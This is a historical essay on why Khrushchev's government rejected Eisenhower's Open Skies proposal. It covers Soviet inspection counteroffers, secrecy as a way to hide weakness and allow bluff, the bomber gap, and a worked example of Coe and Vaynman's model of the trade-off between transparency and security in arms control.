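Eisenhower tried to make his offer more definite in his letter of 1 March 1956. If air and ground inspection worked satisfactorily, the United States would be prepared to join other nations in ending the use of new fissionable material for weapons. He still thought it would be hard to agree on general troop reductions at that time. Bulganin called this "a very interesting letter and a very good one," according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Arms Control Plan*. In August, though, Eisenhower complained that Bulganin had never responded to the proposal. The proposal still required the Soviet Union to accept inspection first, and it would have left existing American bombs in place.

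### What Moscow offered to accept

The Soviet government made a series of inspection offers of its own while refusing Open Skies. Clemens and Griffiths and the NATO paper give the terms of those offers.

| Date | Inspection offered | Area | Condition or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 1955 | Ground control posts at ports, railway junctions, highways and airfields | Territory of the states concerned | First stage of conventional reductions |
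| 10 November 1955 | Aerial photography | Not defined | Concluding stage of disarmament |
| 27 March 1956 | Ground posts, and access to conventional units, bases, depots and arms factories | Territory and foreign bases of the signatories | Part of an agreement on conventional reductions, with the control organ in place one month before they began |
| 17 November 1956 | Aerial photography | Up to 800 kilometers on either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces in Europe | Consent of the states concerned; no stage given |
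| 30 April 1957 | Aerial photography and a reduced set of ground posts | Air zones in Europe and the Far East; posts in the countries of the two alliances, but only in the eastern United States and the western border regions of the Soviet Union | Partial measures, with posts at airfields delayed until a second stage |

The ground posts suited a war that began with large movements of troops and equipment. In his letter of September 1955, Bulganin reminded Eisenhower, as one military man to another, that modern war required armies of millions and enormous quantities of equipment. These had to pass through ports, junctions and airfields, where inspectors would notice them. When Eisenhower objected at Geneva that the posts would need too many inspectors, Khrushchev said their purpose was to reveal any forward movement of national forces. Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied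 with land warfare. This would be understandable, since Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with some three million men. But the posts would have been much less useful against bombers, which could take off from their ordinary bases.

Bulganin wrote in September 1955 that the powers could agree on measures against surprise attack right away. But according to NATO, he told Eisenhower on 11 September 1956 that even the ground posts in the Soviet plan had value only as an integral part of arms reductions. The Soviet government was thus applying to its own inspection plan the same condition it had used against Eisenhower's, which makes it harder to dismiss that condition as an excuse to keep out American cameras.

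The plan of 27 March 1956 was probably the most generous of these offers. It would have given inspectors access to factories making conventional arms. In May 1955 the Soviet government had said that distrust did not permit such access. Clemens and Griffiths thought the plan gave the West a better opening on inspection than the May plan had, and that most commentators of the time overlooked it. However, the plan did not ban the production of nuclear weapons or provide for inspectors to look for them.

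In its declaration of 17 November 1956, the Soviet government first defined an area where it would allow aerial photography. It repeated that such photography did not solve the problems of supervising disarmament or preventing aggression. It was willing to consider the idea only because the other side had made it a condition of agreement. The offer came during the crises over Hungary and Suez and received little attention, according to Papers Past's *Disarmament Exchanges*, a New Zealand press comment on the Western replies.

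The zone extended the same distance on each side, but the exchange was unequal. According to the NATO analysis, the western half would include all of West Germany and the Low Countries, substantial parts of France and some of eastern England. The eastern half would include East Germany, most of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but only a small piece of the Soviet Union. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* of 31 December 1956, Eisenhower welcomed the Soviet government's apparent change of attitude but regretted that it was still unwilling to discuss the basic element of his plan, inspection of "the centers of our military power."

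In the spring of 1957 the United States proposed moving the European zone farther east and adding another in the Far East. On 30 April the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, accepted both ideas in principle but redrew the areas. Clemens and Griffiths write that his version covered huge areas with Western bases and relatively little Soviet territory, though Soviet diplomats said informally that the limits were negotiable. Zorin also offered less ground inspection than his government had in 1955 and 1956. His proposal left out the principle of unimpeded access and delayed posts at airfields until nuclear weapons were completely prohibited. He could argue that the few partial measures now under discussion needed less inspection than a full disarmament program. But this meant that Moscow had promised its widest access in comprehensive schemes that nobody was close to carrying out.

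### Was espionage the real objection?

The Soviet leaders' behavior suggests that their fear of espionage was sincere. Khrushchev raised it within hours of Eisenhower's speech, in a private conversation with no audience to impress, and Marshal Zhukov supported him. Molotov made the argument more explicit in November. It evidently came up again, because Eisenhower wrote in his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* of 4 August 1956 that he understood Moscow to be rejecting his plan as "an intelligence operation." He did not deny that the flights would collect intelligence, but replied that intelligence showing that neither country was preparing a massive attack was desirable and necessary. The two governments largely agreed about what the flights would do, but disagreed about whether they would make the Soviet Union safer.

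The Soviet counteroffers are also what one would expect from a government that feared a land attack from Europe and wanted to keep the United States from learning where Soviet bases and factories were. The Soviet government was willing to let foreigners photograph its allies' territory and watch the places where an invading army would gather, but it kept most of its own territory out of the areas it named for aerial photography. A government that rejected all inspection on principle, or only wanted publicity, would have had little reason to make such detailed proposals or to hint that the boundaries could move. But the zones were also good bargaining positions, since they would have exposed more of the West than of the Soviet Union, and that alone could explain part of their shape.

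The Soviet demand that disarmament come before inspection was older than Open Skies. It also helped Moscow by turning attention from Soviet secrecy to American bombs. Yet it overlapped with the fear of espionage, since information about Soviet bases was most dangerous while the United States had the weapons to attack them. Only an American offer of substantial reductions along with the flights could have distinguished the two motives, and the Joint Chiefs had opposed even Stassen's modest cuts. Khrushchev's disarmament program of September 1959 suggests that a few cuts would not have been enough. It called for states to abolish their armed forces within four years, and allowed a general system of aerial observation only after they had finished.

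## What did the Soviet Union gain from secrecy?

In 1955 the United States had about 2,400 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 200, according to Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table based on an older count, puts the American total at 3,057, including 2,200 that bombers could deliver. The Soviet figure is an outside estimate and may be quite inaccurate, but the United States probably had at least ten times as many warheads.

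The two countries differed even more in which targets they could reach. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs, *Khrushchev Remembers* (1974), that American bombers based around the Soviet Union could hit all its economic and administrative centers. Bulganin's letter of September 1955 listed the countries that had these bases, including Britain, Turkey and Japan. The bases suited the B-47, a medium-range jet bomber, and the United States eventually built more than 2,000 B-47s.

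The Soviet Union had no bases near the United States. Its new jet bomber, the M-4, which NATO called the Bison, had a range of about 8,000 kilometers. New York is about 7,500 kilometers from Moscow, so the plane could reach America but not return. Khrushchev recalled that its designer suggested bombing the United States and landing in Mexico, and that the leaders replied, "What do you think Mexico is — our mother-in-law?" The Tu-95, a propeller-driven bomber, could fly about 12,000 kilometers, but Khrushchev thought it flew too slowly and too low to survive American air defenses. The Soviet Union also had few of these planes, with only about 30 M-4s a year after Geneva.

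Stalin had been desperate enough about the problem to consider basing bombers on the Arctic ice. Khrushchev's son Sergei, who later worked as an engineer on Soviet missiles, described the scheme in American Heritage's *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass* (1999). Stalin ordered 10,000 light bombers with a range of about 1,500 miles. The generals knew the plan was impractical but did not dare tell him, and it ended when he died in 1953.

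The Soviet Union had more than five million men under arms when Stalin died, and Khrushchev wrote that it could "blast into dust" America's allies in Europe and Asia. An American attack would have put those allies in great danger. But Soviet leaders had almost no means of striking back at the United States itself, and they did not want the Americans to know this.

### Hiding a small force

An attacker needs to know where the other side's bombers are to catch them on the ground. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 60 suitable airfields and keeps its long-range bombers at three of them. An attacker would have to strike all 60 at about the same time unless it had recent photographs showing which three to strike. The smaller the force, the more its owner gains from hiding it, because a few successful strikes could destroy all of it.

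The M-4 bombers show how exposed the Soviet force was. In July 1956 an American spy plane photographed 30 of them on one airfield near Leningrad. American analysts later learned that these were all the M-4s the Soviet Union had, so one hydrogen bomb could have destroyed the whole fleet.

Khrushchev worried about the same danger when he turned from bombers to missiles. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7 or Semyorka, stood on a launching pad that he compared to a huge tabletop. He feared that reconnaissance planes or satellites would find it and the Americans would destroy it before it could take off. He had noticed that even the camouflaged antiaircraft missile sites around Moscow were visible from a passenger plane coming in to land. He proposed putting the missiles in covered shafts, so that an enemy would have to find each shaft and hit it directly. By his account, Soviet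 engineers rejected the idea until they learned that the Americans were doing it.

Most of this evidence comes from after 1955, and the R-7 did not yet exist that year. *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, another article by Sergei, published in American Heritage, contains a smaller piece of evidence from the summit itself. His father came home from Geneva with a yellow brochure that Eisenhower had given him to advertise Open Skies. Its photographs, taken from six miles up, started with a whole city and moved in to houses, cars, and finally a man in a lounge chair reading a newspaper. The brochure was supposed to show how well the flights could reassure both sides, but according to Sergei, it convinced his father that he must keep American planes out of Soviet skies.

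### Hiding weakness

A government may also want to hide how many weapons it has. An enemy that thinks a country has 300 bombers when it has only 30 may decide against an attack it would otherwise risk. A complete aerial survey would reveal the number of planes and their locations.

In a 1999 essay, Sergei Khrushchev wrote that his father, Nikita Khrushchev, had nothing against the idea of Open Skies but rejected it because he was afraid the flights would show the Americans how far behind the Soviet Union was. Sergei called this "our most important secret" and said his father thought the Americans might strike first if they learned it. According to Sergei, his father kept opposing inspections in later years for the same reason.

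This is the most direct explanation from anyone close to Khrushchev, but it has weaknesses. Sergei was a 20-year-old student at the time of the summit and published the essay 44 years later. He does not quote a particular conversation in which his father told him this. He was also defending his father's reputation and presents him throughout as a man of peace whom the Americans misunderstood.

Some of what Sergei says is demonstrably wrong or comes from later reading. He says his father learned what Prime Minister Eden was doing during the Suez crisis of 1956 from the Cambridge spy ring of highly placed British officials. But two of its members, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, had fled to Moscow in 1951, and Kim Philby had lost his intelligence post the same year. Sergei also writes that the Soviet Union had 426 warheads in 1956 and that the United States had 10.8 times as many. Dividing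 the 4,618 American warheads in Gartner's table for that year by 426 gives the same ratio, so he probably took at least the American number from a published estimate. He is more believable about things he saw himself, such as the brochure.

Khrushchev's memoirs support his son on the main point. Khrushchev recalled that he and Zhukov agreed in principle to inspection of the border regions and to flights a certain distance inside the frontier, but would not let foreign inspectors travel all over the country. He said the inspectors would have found the Soviet Union in a relatively weak position, which "might have encouraged them to attack us." He was talking about arms control in general and did not mention Open Skies by name. But he said Zhukov was defense minister at the time, which dates the decision to between February 1955 and October 1957. The limits he described also resemble the zones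 the Soviet government proposed in November 1956 and April 1957.

Khrushchev gave the same reason for refusing American inspection proposals when he met Eisenhower at Camp David in 1959. The proposals again included reconnaissance flights over both countries. Khrushchev said the United States was far ahead in warheads and the means of delivering them, had bases on all sides of the Soviet Union, and was out of range of Soviet bombers. He thought international controls could not be equal while this imbalance lasted.

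Khrushchev dictated these recollections between 1967 and 1971, after his colleagues had removed him from power. The publishers had the first tapes checked by voiceprint, and there is little reason to doubt that the words are his, but their truth is less certain. In the foreword, Edward Crankshaw, a British writer on the Soviet Union, warned readers to expect evasions, contradictions and "downright lies," and he thought the book was valuable mainly for the state of mind it revealed. That may be enough here, because what matters is what Khrushchev feared, whether or not he was right.

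Khrushchev was a proud man, and he probably found it uncomfortable to admit in his memoir that the Soviet Union had been weak. But the admission also made his refusal of Open Skies look prudent and the later Soviet missile force look like his achievement. The memoir also isn't fully independent of Sergei's account, because Khrushchev's family encouraged him to record his memories and questioned him about them.

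Oleg Troyanovsky, a diplomat who worked for Khrushchev but was not a relative, recalled suggestions, probably from the military, that the government should protest against American spy flights. Khrushchev replied that a protest "will show our weakness; we can't shoot them down." Troyanovsky said this in an interview published by the National Security Archive. The interviewer did not ask him why Khrushchev rejected Open Skies. The Soviet government did send a note after the first flights in 1956, as Khrushchev's son Sergei describes, so Khrushchev did not always stay silent. Sergei says his father was reluctant even then because he thought the Americans would enjoy his complaints.

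Khrushchev was similarly cautious about space. He believed that the Americans might have been willing to cooperate for a time after the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but he refused because he would have had to show them the R-7 missile. He expected them to copy its booster and build more than the Soviet Union could. They would also have discovered the missile's military defects, so that "we would have been both giving away our strength and revealing our weakness." A state that is behind overall may still lead in one technology, and inspection could end that lead as well as expose the state's weaknesses.

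Khrushchev's son Sergei says that his father became more willing to be open as Soviet forces grew, which is what we would expect if fear of exposure was the real motive. When President John F. Kennedy suggested a joint flight to the moon in June 1961, the Soviet Union had deployed only six intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev did not reply because he thought the project might reveal how few he had. By the time Kennedy repeated the offer in 1963, the Soviet Union had several dozen, and Khrushchev thought that letting the Americans know about them would benefit everyone by discouraging an attack. American satellites were also already photographing the country, so there was less left to hide.

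Khrushchev went further in retirement, which was easier once he no longer had to persuade the generals. He said he would now accept inspection of all military bases, especially airfields, because the Soviet Union was no longer far behind. He answered the objection about spies by saying that each side would learn as much as the other, and that arms inspection was basically the same as military intelligence anyway. He would still have protected some secrets at first by showing inspectors finished weapons as they left the factory without letting them analyze the technology.

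The Americans might not have attacked even if they had known the truth. Eisenhower told Khrushchev at Camp David that he feared war very much, and Khrushchev believed him. But Khrushchev thought that some powerful Americans wanted to finish off the Soviet Union while they still could. He said that if his government had given the West a chance, war would have come during Dulles's lifetime. According to Sergei, the German surprise attack of June 1941 also still dominated thinking in the Kremlin. Soviet leaders would have been reluctant to rest the country's safety on their impression of one president, who would leave office within a few years.

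### Making bluff possible

Secrecy also let Soviet leaders claim forces they did not have. In July 1955, the month of the Geneva summit, ten M-4s flew over the crowd at the Aviation Day display outside Moscow. According to the usual account, they flew out of sight, turned around and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28 bombers when there were only 18. Some Western analysts concluded that the Soviet Union might have 800 by 1960. The trick would not have worked if American aircraft had been free to photograph every Soviet airfield the following week.

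Khrushchev then made similar claims about missiles. Troyanovsky recalled that Khrushchev announced on a visit to Britain in April 1956 that Soviet missiles could now hit any spot in the world. Troyanovsky said this was untrue and called it "anticipatory bluffing." Sergei reports that the Soviet Union was then building only one type of ballistic missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. During the same visit, at the prime minister's country house, Khrushchev cheerfully told his hosts how many warheads it would take to wipe out their island.

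That autumn the Soviet government sent threatening letters to Britain, France and Israel, which had attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis. The three countries stopped fighting soon afterward, and Sergei believes the letters worked. He leaves out the pressure from the United States, which was pushing its allies hard to stop and refused to support the pound. Most historians think this pressure mattered more. But Khrushchev evidently saw the outcome as a success, because he used threats again in later crises.

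Khrushchev's best-known boast was that the Soviet Union was producing missiles "like sausages." His son Sergei asked how he could say so when the country had no more than half a dozen intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev laughed and said the number did not matter because he was not planning to start a war. It was enough if the Americans believed he could hit back hard. He also told journalists about a "global missile" that would put a warhead into orbit, a few months after Sergei's organization had begun working on it. Sergei was upset that he had given away the secret, but Khrushchev told him that it was a propaganda weapon and that no government would really allow anyone to put a nuclear warhead into orbit.

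Khrushchev admitted some of this in his memoirs. He called his claim that a Soviet antimissile missile could hit a fly "just rhetoric to make our adversaries think twice." He described the early R-7 as only a symbolic threat to the United States. At first the missile needed guidance stations every 500 kilometers along its path to find its target.

The CIA (1960) studied Khrushchev's speeches since 1957 as serious evidence of what he thought. It concluded that he believed the Soviet Union had recently reached an approximate balance with the United States, and that he was becoming more confident about the Soviet position. This was partly right, since Khrushchev was genuinely enthusiastic about missiles. But he had only a few that could reach America, and he sounded much less confident in private remarks to his son than in his speeches.

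Sergei describes the bluff as a way of preventing an attack, but Khrushchev also used it to make demands. He issued ultimatums calling on the Western powers to give up their occupation rights in Berlin. Troyanovsky said that these involved some bluffing and that Khrushchev did not quite know what he would do next. *Khrushchev's Cold War*, by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, draws on the records of the Soviet leadership and, according to a review from the Hudson Institute, portrays him as the chief disturber of world peace in those years. This is hard to reconcile with his son's picture of a leader who only wanted to be left alone. Khrushchev may have wanted at first to hide Soviet weakness, then found that other governments' uncertainty about his forces was useful for other purposes.

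Bluff probably did not play a large part in the decision of July 1955. The Aviation Day flight had just taken place, but the missile claims came later, and no record shows that Khrushchev turned down inspection so that he could boast. But keeping inspectors out did make his claims harder to disprove, and American spy planes disproved them only gradually over the next five years.

### Control at home

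Secrecy also gave the Soviet government a powerful hold over its own officials and scientists, because it could treat sharing information as treason. Under Stalin, even members of the leadership could not ask about nuclear weapons or the means of delivering them. Khrushchev recalled that they were sometimes present when others discussed these subjects, and that they were not ready to take over when Stalin died. In the late 1930s, Stalin's police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, for supposedly divulging aviation secrets, and he went on designing planes in prison.

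Some of these habits continued under Khrushchev. His government usually discouraged its leading nuclear scientists from traveling abroad and sent less important experts to international conferences, because it feared that foreign intelligence services would kidnap the people who knew most. At Camp David in 1959, the Americans proposed larger exchanges of students, scientists and tourists, and shops in each country selling the other's books. Khrushchev thought many of these suggestions were meant "to make us open our borders," but he was talking about people and books, and he considered the subject less important than disarmament.

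There is much less reason to think that Khrushchev rejected Open Skies out of concern about political control. Aircrews with a Soviet representative on board would have had little chance to talk to ordinary citizens, while the ground control posts that Moscow itself proposed would have put foreigners at railway junctions and ports for months or years. If Moscow had mainly worried about contact between foreigners and the population, it should have preferred the planes. The photographs might have embarrassed the government by showing prison camps or poor villages, but no known statement by Khrushchev or his associates suggests that this worried them.

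### What secrecy cost

Refusing inspection made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it was. Sergei writes that the Western governments at Geneva thought it must be hiding something very threatening, when "the Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide." He could not know how those governments reasoned. But the Quantico panel had already recommended that the United States arm faster if Moscow refused, and American intelligence overestimated Soviet military strength in the following years, which fits his account.

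The supposed Soviet lead in long-range bombers became known as the bomber gap. The American estimates suggest that the mistake had several causes, though popular accounts often trace it to the Aviation Day flight. Magazines had been reporting on the new Soviet bomber since early 1954. When the spy plane photographed 30 M-4s near Leningrad in July 1956, analysts multiplied the count on the assumption that other bases had similar numbers. In November 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, predicted 150 to 250 Soviet heavy bombers by 1958 and more than 600 in the 1960s. This was below the early figure of 800 but far too high, since the Soviet Union built only about a hundred M-4s in all.

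The CIA began to correct the error fairly soon. In April 1958 Sherman Kent, who oversaw its estimates, reported that production seemed to be winding down and that its bomber estimates should be lower. The Air Force disagreed, and the next month it suggested that the missing bombers might be coming from factories at Kuybyshev, Kazan and Irkutsk and going to three other bases, none of which an American plane had photographed. A flight over Kuybyshev in December 1959 found no sign of them. As long as part of the country was closed, officials who wanted to believe in a large Soviet force could say it was there.

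The photographs of 1956 had made the estimate worse because they covered only one of the bases. Under Open Skies, American planes would also have photographed the others and found no M-4s there. This would have spared the Soviet Union the exaggerated estimates, but the Americans would have learned how few M-4s it had, which Khrushchev was trying to hide.

The bomber gap's effect on the size of American forces is uncertain. The Air Force used the gap to press for faster production of the B-52, its new long-range bomber, and the United States built almost 750 of them. But the B-47 program was already well under way, and the Air Force wanted a large bomber fleet for its own reasons. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, though for several years he could not prove it. One can say only that Soviet secrecy gave supporters of the buildup an argument that their opponents could not easily refute.

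The missile boasts had a similar effect. Sergei admits that they helped the American military get money, and says that belief in Soviet superiority helped bring Kennedy to the White House. He exaggerates when he adds that only America took part in the missile race. According to Atomic Archive, the Soviet stockpile grew from 200 warheads in 1955 to 6,144 in 1965, while the American one grew from 2,422 to 31,139. The American lead fell from about twelve to one to about five to one, but the difference grew from about 2,200 warheads to almost 25,000. By 1965 the Soviet Union was far better able to retaliate, but it also faced a far larger arsenal.

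Secrecy also did some damage inside the Soviet armed forces. In *On Soviet Missile Development*, a magazine extract from his memoirs, Khrushchev recalled watching a map exercise of the Black Sea Fleet in the 1950s. When an officer described how his ships were sinking the enemy's, Khrushchev interrupted to say that in a real war the officer's own ships would already have been sunk by missiles launched from planes. The officer had never heard of such missiles, although the Soviet Union had them itself. Khrushchev blamed the leadership for keeping them secret, and the leadership decided to tell its commanders more.

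### Which gains were real?

The best-supported explanation is that Soviet leaders wanted to hide their weakness because they thought it might invite an attack. Khrushchev said this about inspection in these years, his son said it about Open Skies, and Troyanovsky heard Khrushchev reason similarly about the spy flights. These are late recollections, and nobody has produced a document from July 1955 in which Khrushchev gives this reason. But he would hardly have admitted it to Eisenhower, and his conduct over the next eight years fits this explanation well.

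The wish to hide where the bombers were is harder to document for 1955, though Molotov's warning about surprise attack that November suggests it. It is also difficult to separate from the wish to hide how few bombers there were, since the same photographs would have shown both. Khrushchev's bluffing is very well documented, but it came mostly after he had refused the proposal, so it looks more like a benefit of secrecy than a reason for it. Political control explains much of the Soviet Union's general secrecy but little of its decision to refuse these flights.

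Whether secrecy made the Soviet Union safer depends on what the Americans would have done with the photographs. If they had been looking for a chance to attack, secrecy gave Khrushchev the eight years he needed to build a force that could strike back. If Eisenhower was as afraid of war as he said, the photographs would mainly have shown him he had less to fear, and Khrushchev might have faced a smaller American arsenal. In 1955 Khrushchev could not be sure which was true, and wrongly ruling out an American attack would have been far worse for him than an arms race.

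## When does inspection give away too much for an agreement to hold?

An exchange of inspections can give both sides the same rights and still endanger the weaker one, as Khrushchev believed Open Skies would. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this danger is common and is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms. Their mathematical model can be used to calculate how much an inspector can learn before an agreement fails.

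Coe and Vaynman ask why states refuse inspections that could prove they are keeping an arms agreement. Such proof would ease each rival's fear that the other will cheat in secret, which is the usual explanation for why rivals run an expensive arms race when they could, in principle, agree on its likely outcome and save the money. Their answer is that access good enough to prove compliance may also expose the inspected state to attack or pressure, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. The risk comes from collateral information, meaning what an inspector learns beyond whether the state is keeping the agreement. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees where the fuel tanks are.

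### The model

Two states, A and B, repeatedly divide something both want, such as territory or influence. A monitors B, which might arm. In each period, A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. B decides whether to admit A's inspectors and whether to accept the offer. Refusing the offer also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can secretly spend money on a new weapon. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it immediately and has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, B can try again in the next period, though A may have detected the attempt.

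Conflict means any costly step A might take to protect its position, including war, limited strikes, sanctions and its own arms buildup. In 1955, A could stand for the United States, B for the Soviet Union, and the new weapon for a bomber force able to reach American cities and return.

Coe and Vaynman give only algebra. The table uses simpler symbols than theirs and adds invented numbers that satisfy their assumptions. Each period is worth 1 in total and counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

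| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of arming | 0.05 |
| a | Value of conflict to A while B is unarmed and closed to inspectors | 7 |
| b | Value of conflict to B while it is unarmed and closed | 2.5 |
| n | Value of conflict to B once it has the new weapon | 6.5 |
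| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt to arm | 0.05 closed, 0.8 open |
| a′ | Value of conflict to A while B is open to inspectors | Varies |

With these numbers, the two states end up in conflict if they have no agreement. B could secure about 2.82 by arming in every period, even if A gave it nothing until the weapon worked. A will not accept less than the 7 it could get from conflict. Together they would need 9.82, but B's spending on arms would leave only 9.74 to share.

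### A deal without inspection

Suppose B promises not to arm, A promises it a better share in return, and A relies on its own spies and cameras to catch any cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(n − b) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. Arming costs k and has a chance λ of raising B's prospects from b to n, starting in the next period. The left side is what B stands to lose. S is the surplus the two states gain together by avoiding conflict, here 10 − 7 − 2.5 = 0.5. A can offer B a reward of at most S, because A would do better by fighting than by offering more. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, since A then finds out, or if it fails and A detects it, so the chance of losing it is λ + τ(1 − λ). The formula uses b because conflict would follow if this deal collapsed. The general version replaces b with B's value after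 a collapse.

When A has only a 0.05 chance of detecting an attempt, the left side is 0.9 × 0.145 × 0.5, or about 0.065, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.05, or 0.31, so B would cheat. A could prevent this only by promising B a share worth about 4.88, which would leave A with 5.12, much less than it would get from conflict. If the chance of detection rises to 0.8, the left side becomes 0.369 and the deal can hold. In this example, the chance of detection must be at least about 0.65 for the deal to hold.

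Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It depends on what the agreement limits and how well B can hide things. They note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when both sides are allowed many. In November 1955, Macmillan used the same reasoning against the Soviet plan for total abolition.

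### A deal with inspection

If A's own intelligence catches only one attempt in twenty, B has to let inspectors in. The condition above must then hold with the higher chance of detection, and with the values that conflict would have while B is open. The deal must also meet a security requirement:

1 + δa′ − k + δ[λn + (1 − λ)b] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

This compares the total value to be shared with what the two states could get by breaking the deal. A could use what its inspectors have learned to start a conflict worth a′. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, giving up k for a chance λ of reaching n and otherwise falling back to b. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already shared out by then.

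Suppose inspectors raise the chance of detection to 0.8 and learn nothing else useful, so that a′ is still 7. The left side is then 9.86, less than 10. A has to promise B about 2.92, because B would do better by cheating if it were promised any less. That leaves A with 7.08, slightly more than it would get from conflict, and both states keep the deal.

Now suppose the inspectors also bring home the locations of B's airfields, and this raises the value of conflict to A from 7 to 7.3. A would then rather fight than accept 7.08. The left side rises to 10.13, more than the 10 there is to share. A cannot solve this by keeping a larger part, since B would then cheat or expel the inspectors. More thorough inspection would not help either, because even if A were certain to catch every attempt, B would need about 2.84 to stay in the deal, and 7.3 plus 2.84 is more than 10.

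The limit on a′ is about 7.08 if inspection improves A's prospects in conflict and leaves B's unchanged, and about 7.16 if B loses whatever A gains. The limit is higher in the second case because B has more to fear from getting caught and so needs less reward to comply.

B can foresee all this and will refuse the inspectors at the outset. Even if A planned no attack when it made the offer, B has reason to refuse if A can't convincingly promise never to use what it learns. This is why Khrushchev could tell Eisenhower that he was sure of the president's sincerity and still reject the proposal.

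An increase of 0.3 is enough to ruin the deal because conflict destroys only 0.5 of the 10 in this example. A nuclear war would destroy far more, so photographs would have to improve A's prospects by much more before an attack looked better than peace. If Eisenhower feared war as much as he said, the Soviet Union could have allowed a lot of inspection in 1955 without making an attack attractive to him. But Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know what conflict is worth to each of them, and Khrushchev did not know what it was worth to Eisenhower, let alone to the next president. A government that lacks this knowledge has to allow for the possibility that its rival values conflict more than it admits.

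Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspectors could learn whether B was arming and nothing else of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that B can make its arming as visible as necessary by giving enough access. That was doubtful for nuclear weapons in 1955, since both governments said at Geneva or shortly before that no inspector could be sure of finding hidden bombs. A complete ban might therefore have failed even if the Soviet Union had had no other secrets to protect.

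### What makes the trade-off severe

How fast a′ rises as detection improves depends on the weapon. If the weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, inspectors have to look closely in many places. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few in number and slow to produce material. Assembling a weapon is a smaller job that could be done at various military bases, so inspectors would have to visit them all and would see everything else there.

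How much an inspection gives away also depends on the country. Coe and Vaynman describe two states. In one, the press writes freely about military affairs and civilian firms own the sites inspectors need to visit. In the other, the government controls the press and the armed forces run the sites. The same visit reveals much more about the closed state. They do not name the countries, but the descriptions are close to the United States and the Soviet Union in 1955, and Eisenhower had said much the same over breakfast at Geneva. Better instruments do not necessarily ease the problem, because technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, as Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*.

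### How well does Open Skies fit?

Coe and Vaynman do not test their theory against Open Skies. Their online appendix gives it two sentences in a list of Soviet positions on monitoring, saying that the Soviet Union rejected the proposal and claimed the flights would be used for spying. They use the list to argue that Soviet leaders were weighing the trade-off rather than refusing inspectors out of habit or ideology. A public accusation of spying is weak evidence for this on its own, because a government with other motives might say the same. Khrushchev's later admission that he had feared an attack is much stronger evidence.

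Another difficulty is that Eisenhower did not offer the kind of deal the model describes. In the model, B gives up arming, and in return A gives B a better share. Eisenhower's proposal limited no weapons and made no concession on Germany or anything else in dispute. The Soviet Union was therefore closer to B's position when there is no deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that B then stays closed to inspectors, and they stress that it isn't trying to hide its arming, which A assumes anyway. B stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict, so A would either attack or offer less. On this reading, the Soviet Union would have had reason to refuse even if the trade-off had been fairly mild, since it would have gained nothing in return for the risk.

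Eisenhower answered that both sides would gain reassurance. Coe and Vaynman leave this benefit out of their model because they assume that a state has already released any information that would help it. But Moscow could not have proved that its bombers were idle without also revealing where they were. The model therefore probably understates what Moscow might have gained from the flights, though not what it would have risked.

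The flights were to be mutual, but this makes little difference to the argument, because Soviet flights over the United States would not have made American flights over the Soviet Union any safer for the Soviets. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and inspect, and find that a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either of them.

### The Cold War evidence

American officials had identified the trade-off four years before Open Skies. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA estimate of a proposed count of the two countries' armed forces. The CIA warned that more frequent and thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things, but would also increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US." It listed the collateral information each side would pick up, including the quality of weapons and the standard of training. It expected the United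 States to gain more of this overall because the Soviet system was so closed, although the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research. The CIA's overall conclusions were mixed.

Coe and Vaynman have less evidence for the Soviet side because few internal records are available. They cite the disarmament program that Moscow submitted to the United Nations in 1959, which acknowledged a contradiction between inspectors' need for access and the fear that other states would misuse what they learned. They also cite a top secret American paper of 1963, which judged that the Soviets worried mainly that access to their territory might give the Americans more targets and improve their ability to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. A lesser worry was the presence of any authority on Soviet territory that the leadership did not control.

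The Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections in Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. It had no military secrets to lose there, which suggests that it resisted inspection elsewhere to protect its secrets rather than because it opposed foreign inspectors on principle. The case is not decisive, because Antarctica was not Soviet soil and inspectors there did not challenge the government's authority at home.

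Coe and Vaynman then compare two pairs of negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed that both countries freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defenses at existing levels, with extensive inspection on each other's territory. Moscow refused the inspectors. American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors either, because they might have learned how American warheads were designed. The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited the two countries' missile launchers without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that by then each side could count launchers well enough by satellite, and that the negotiators limited silos and submarines because satellites could not reliably detect the missiles themselves.

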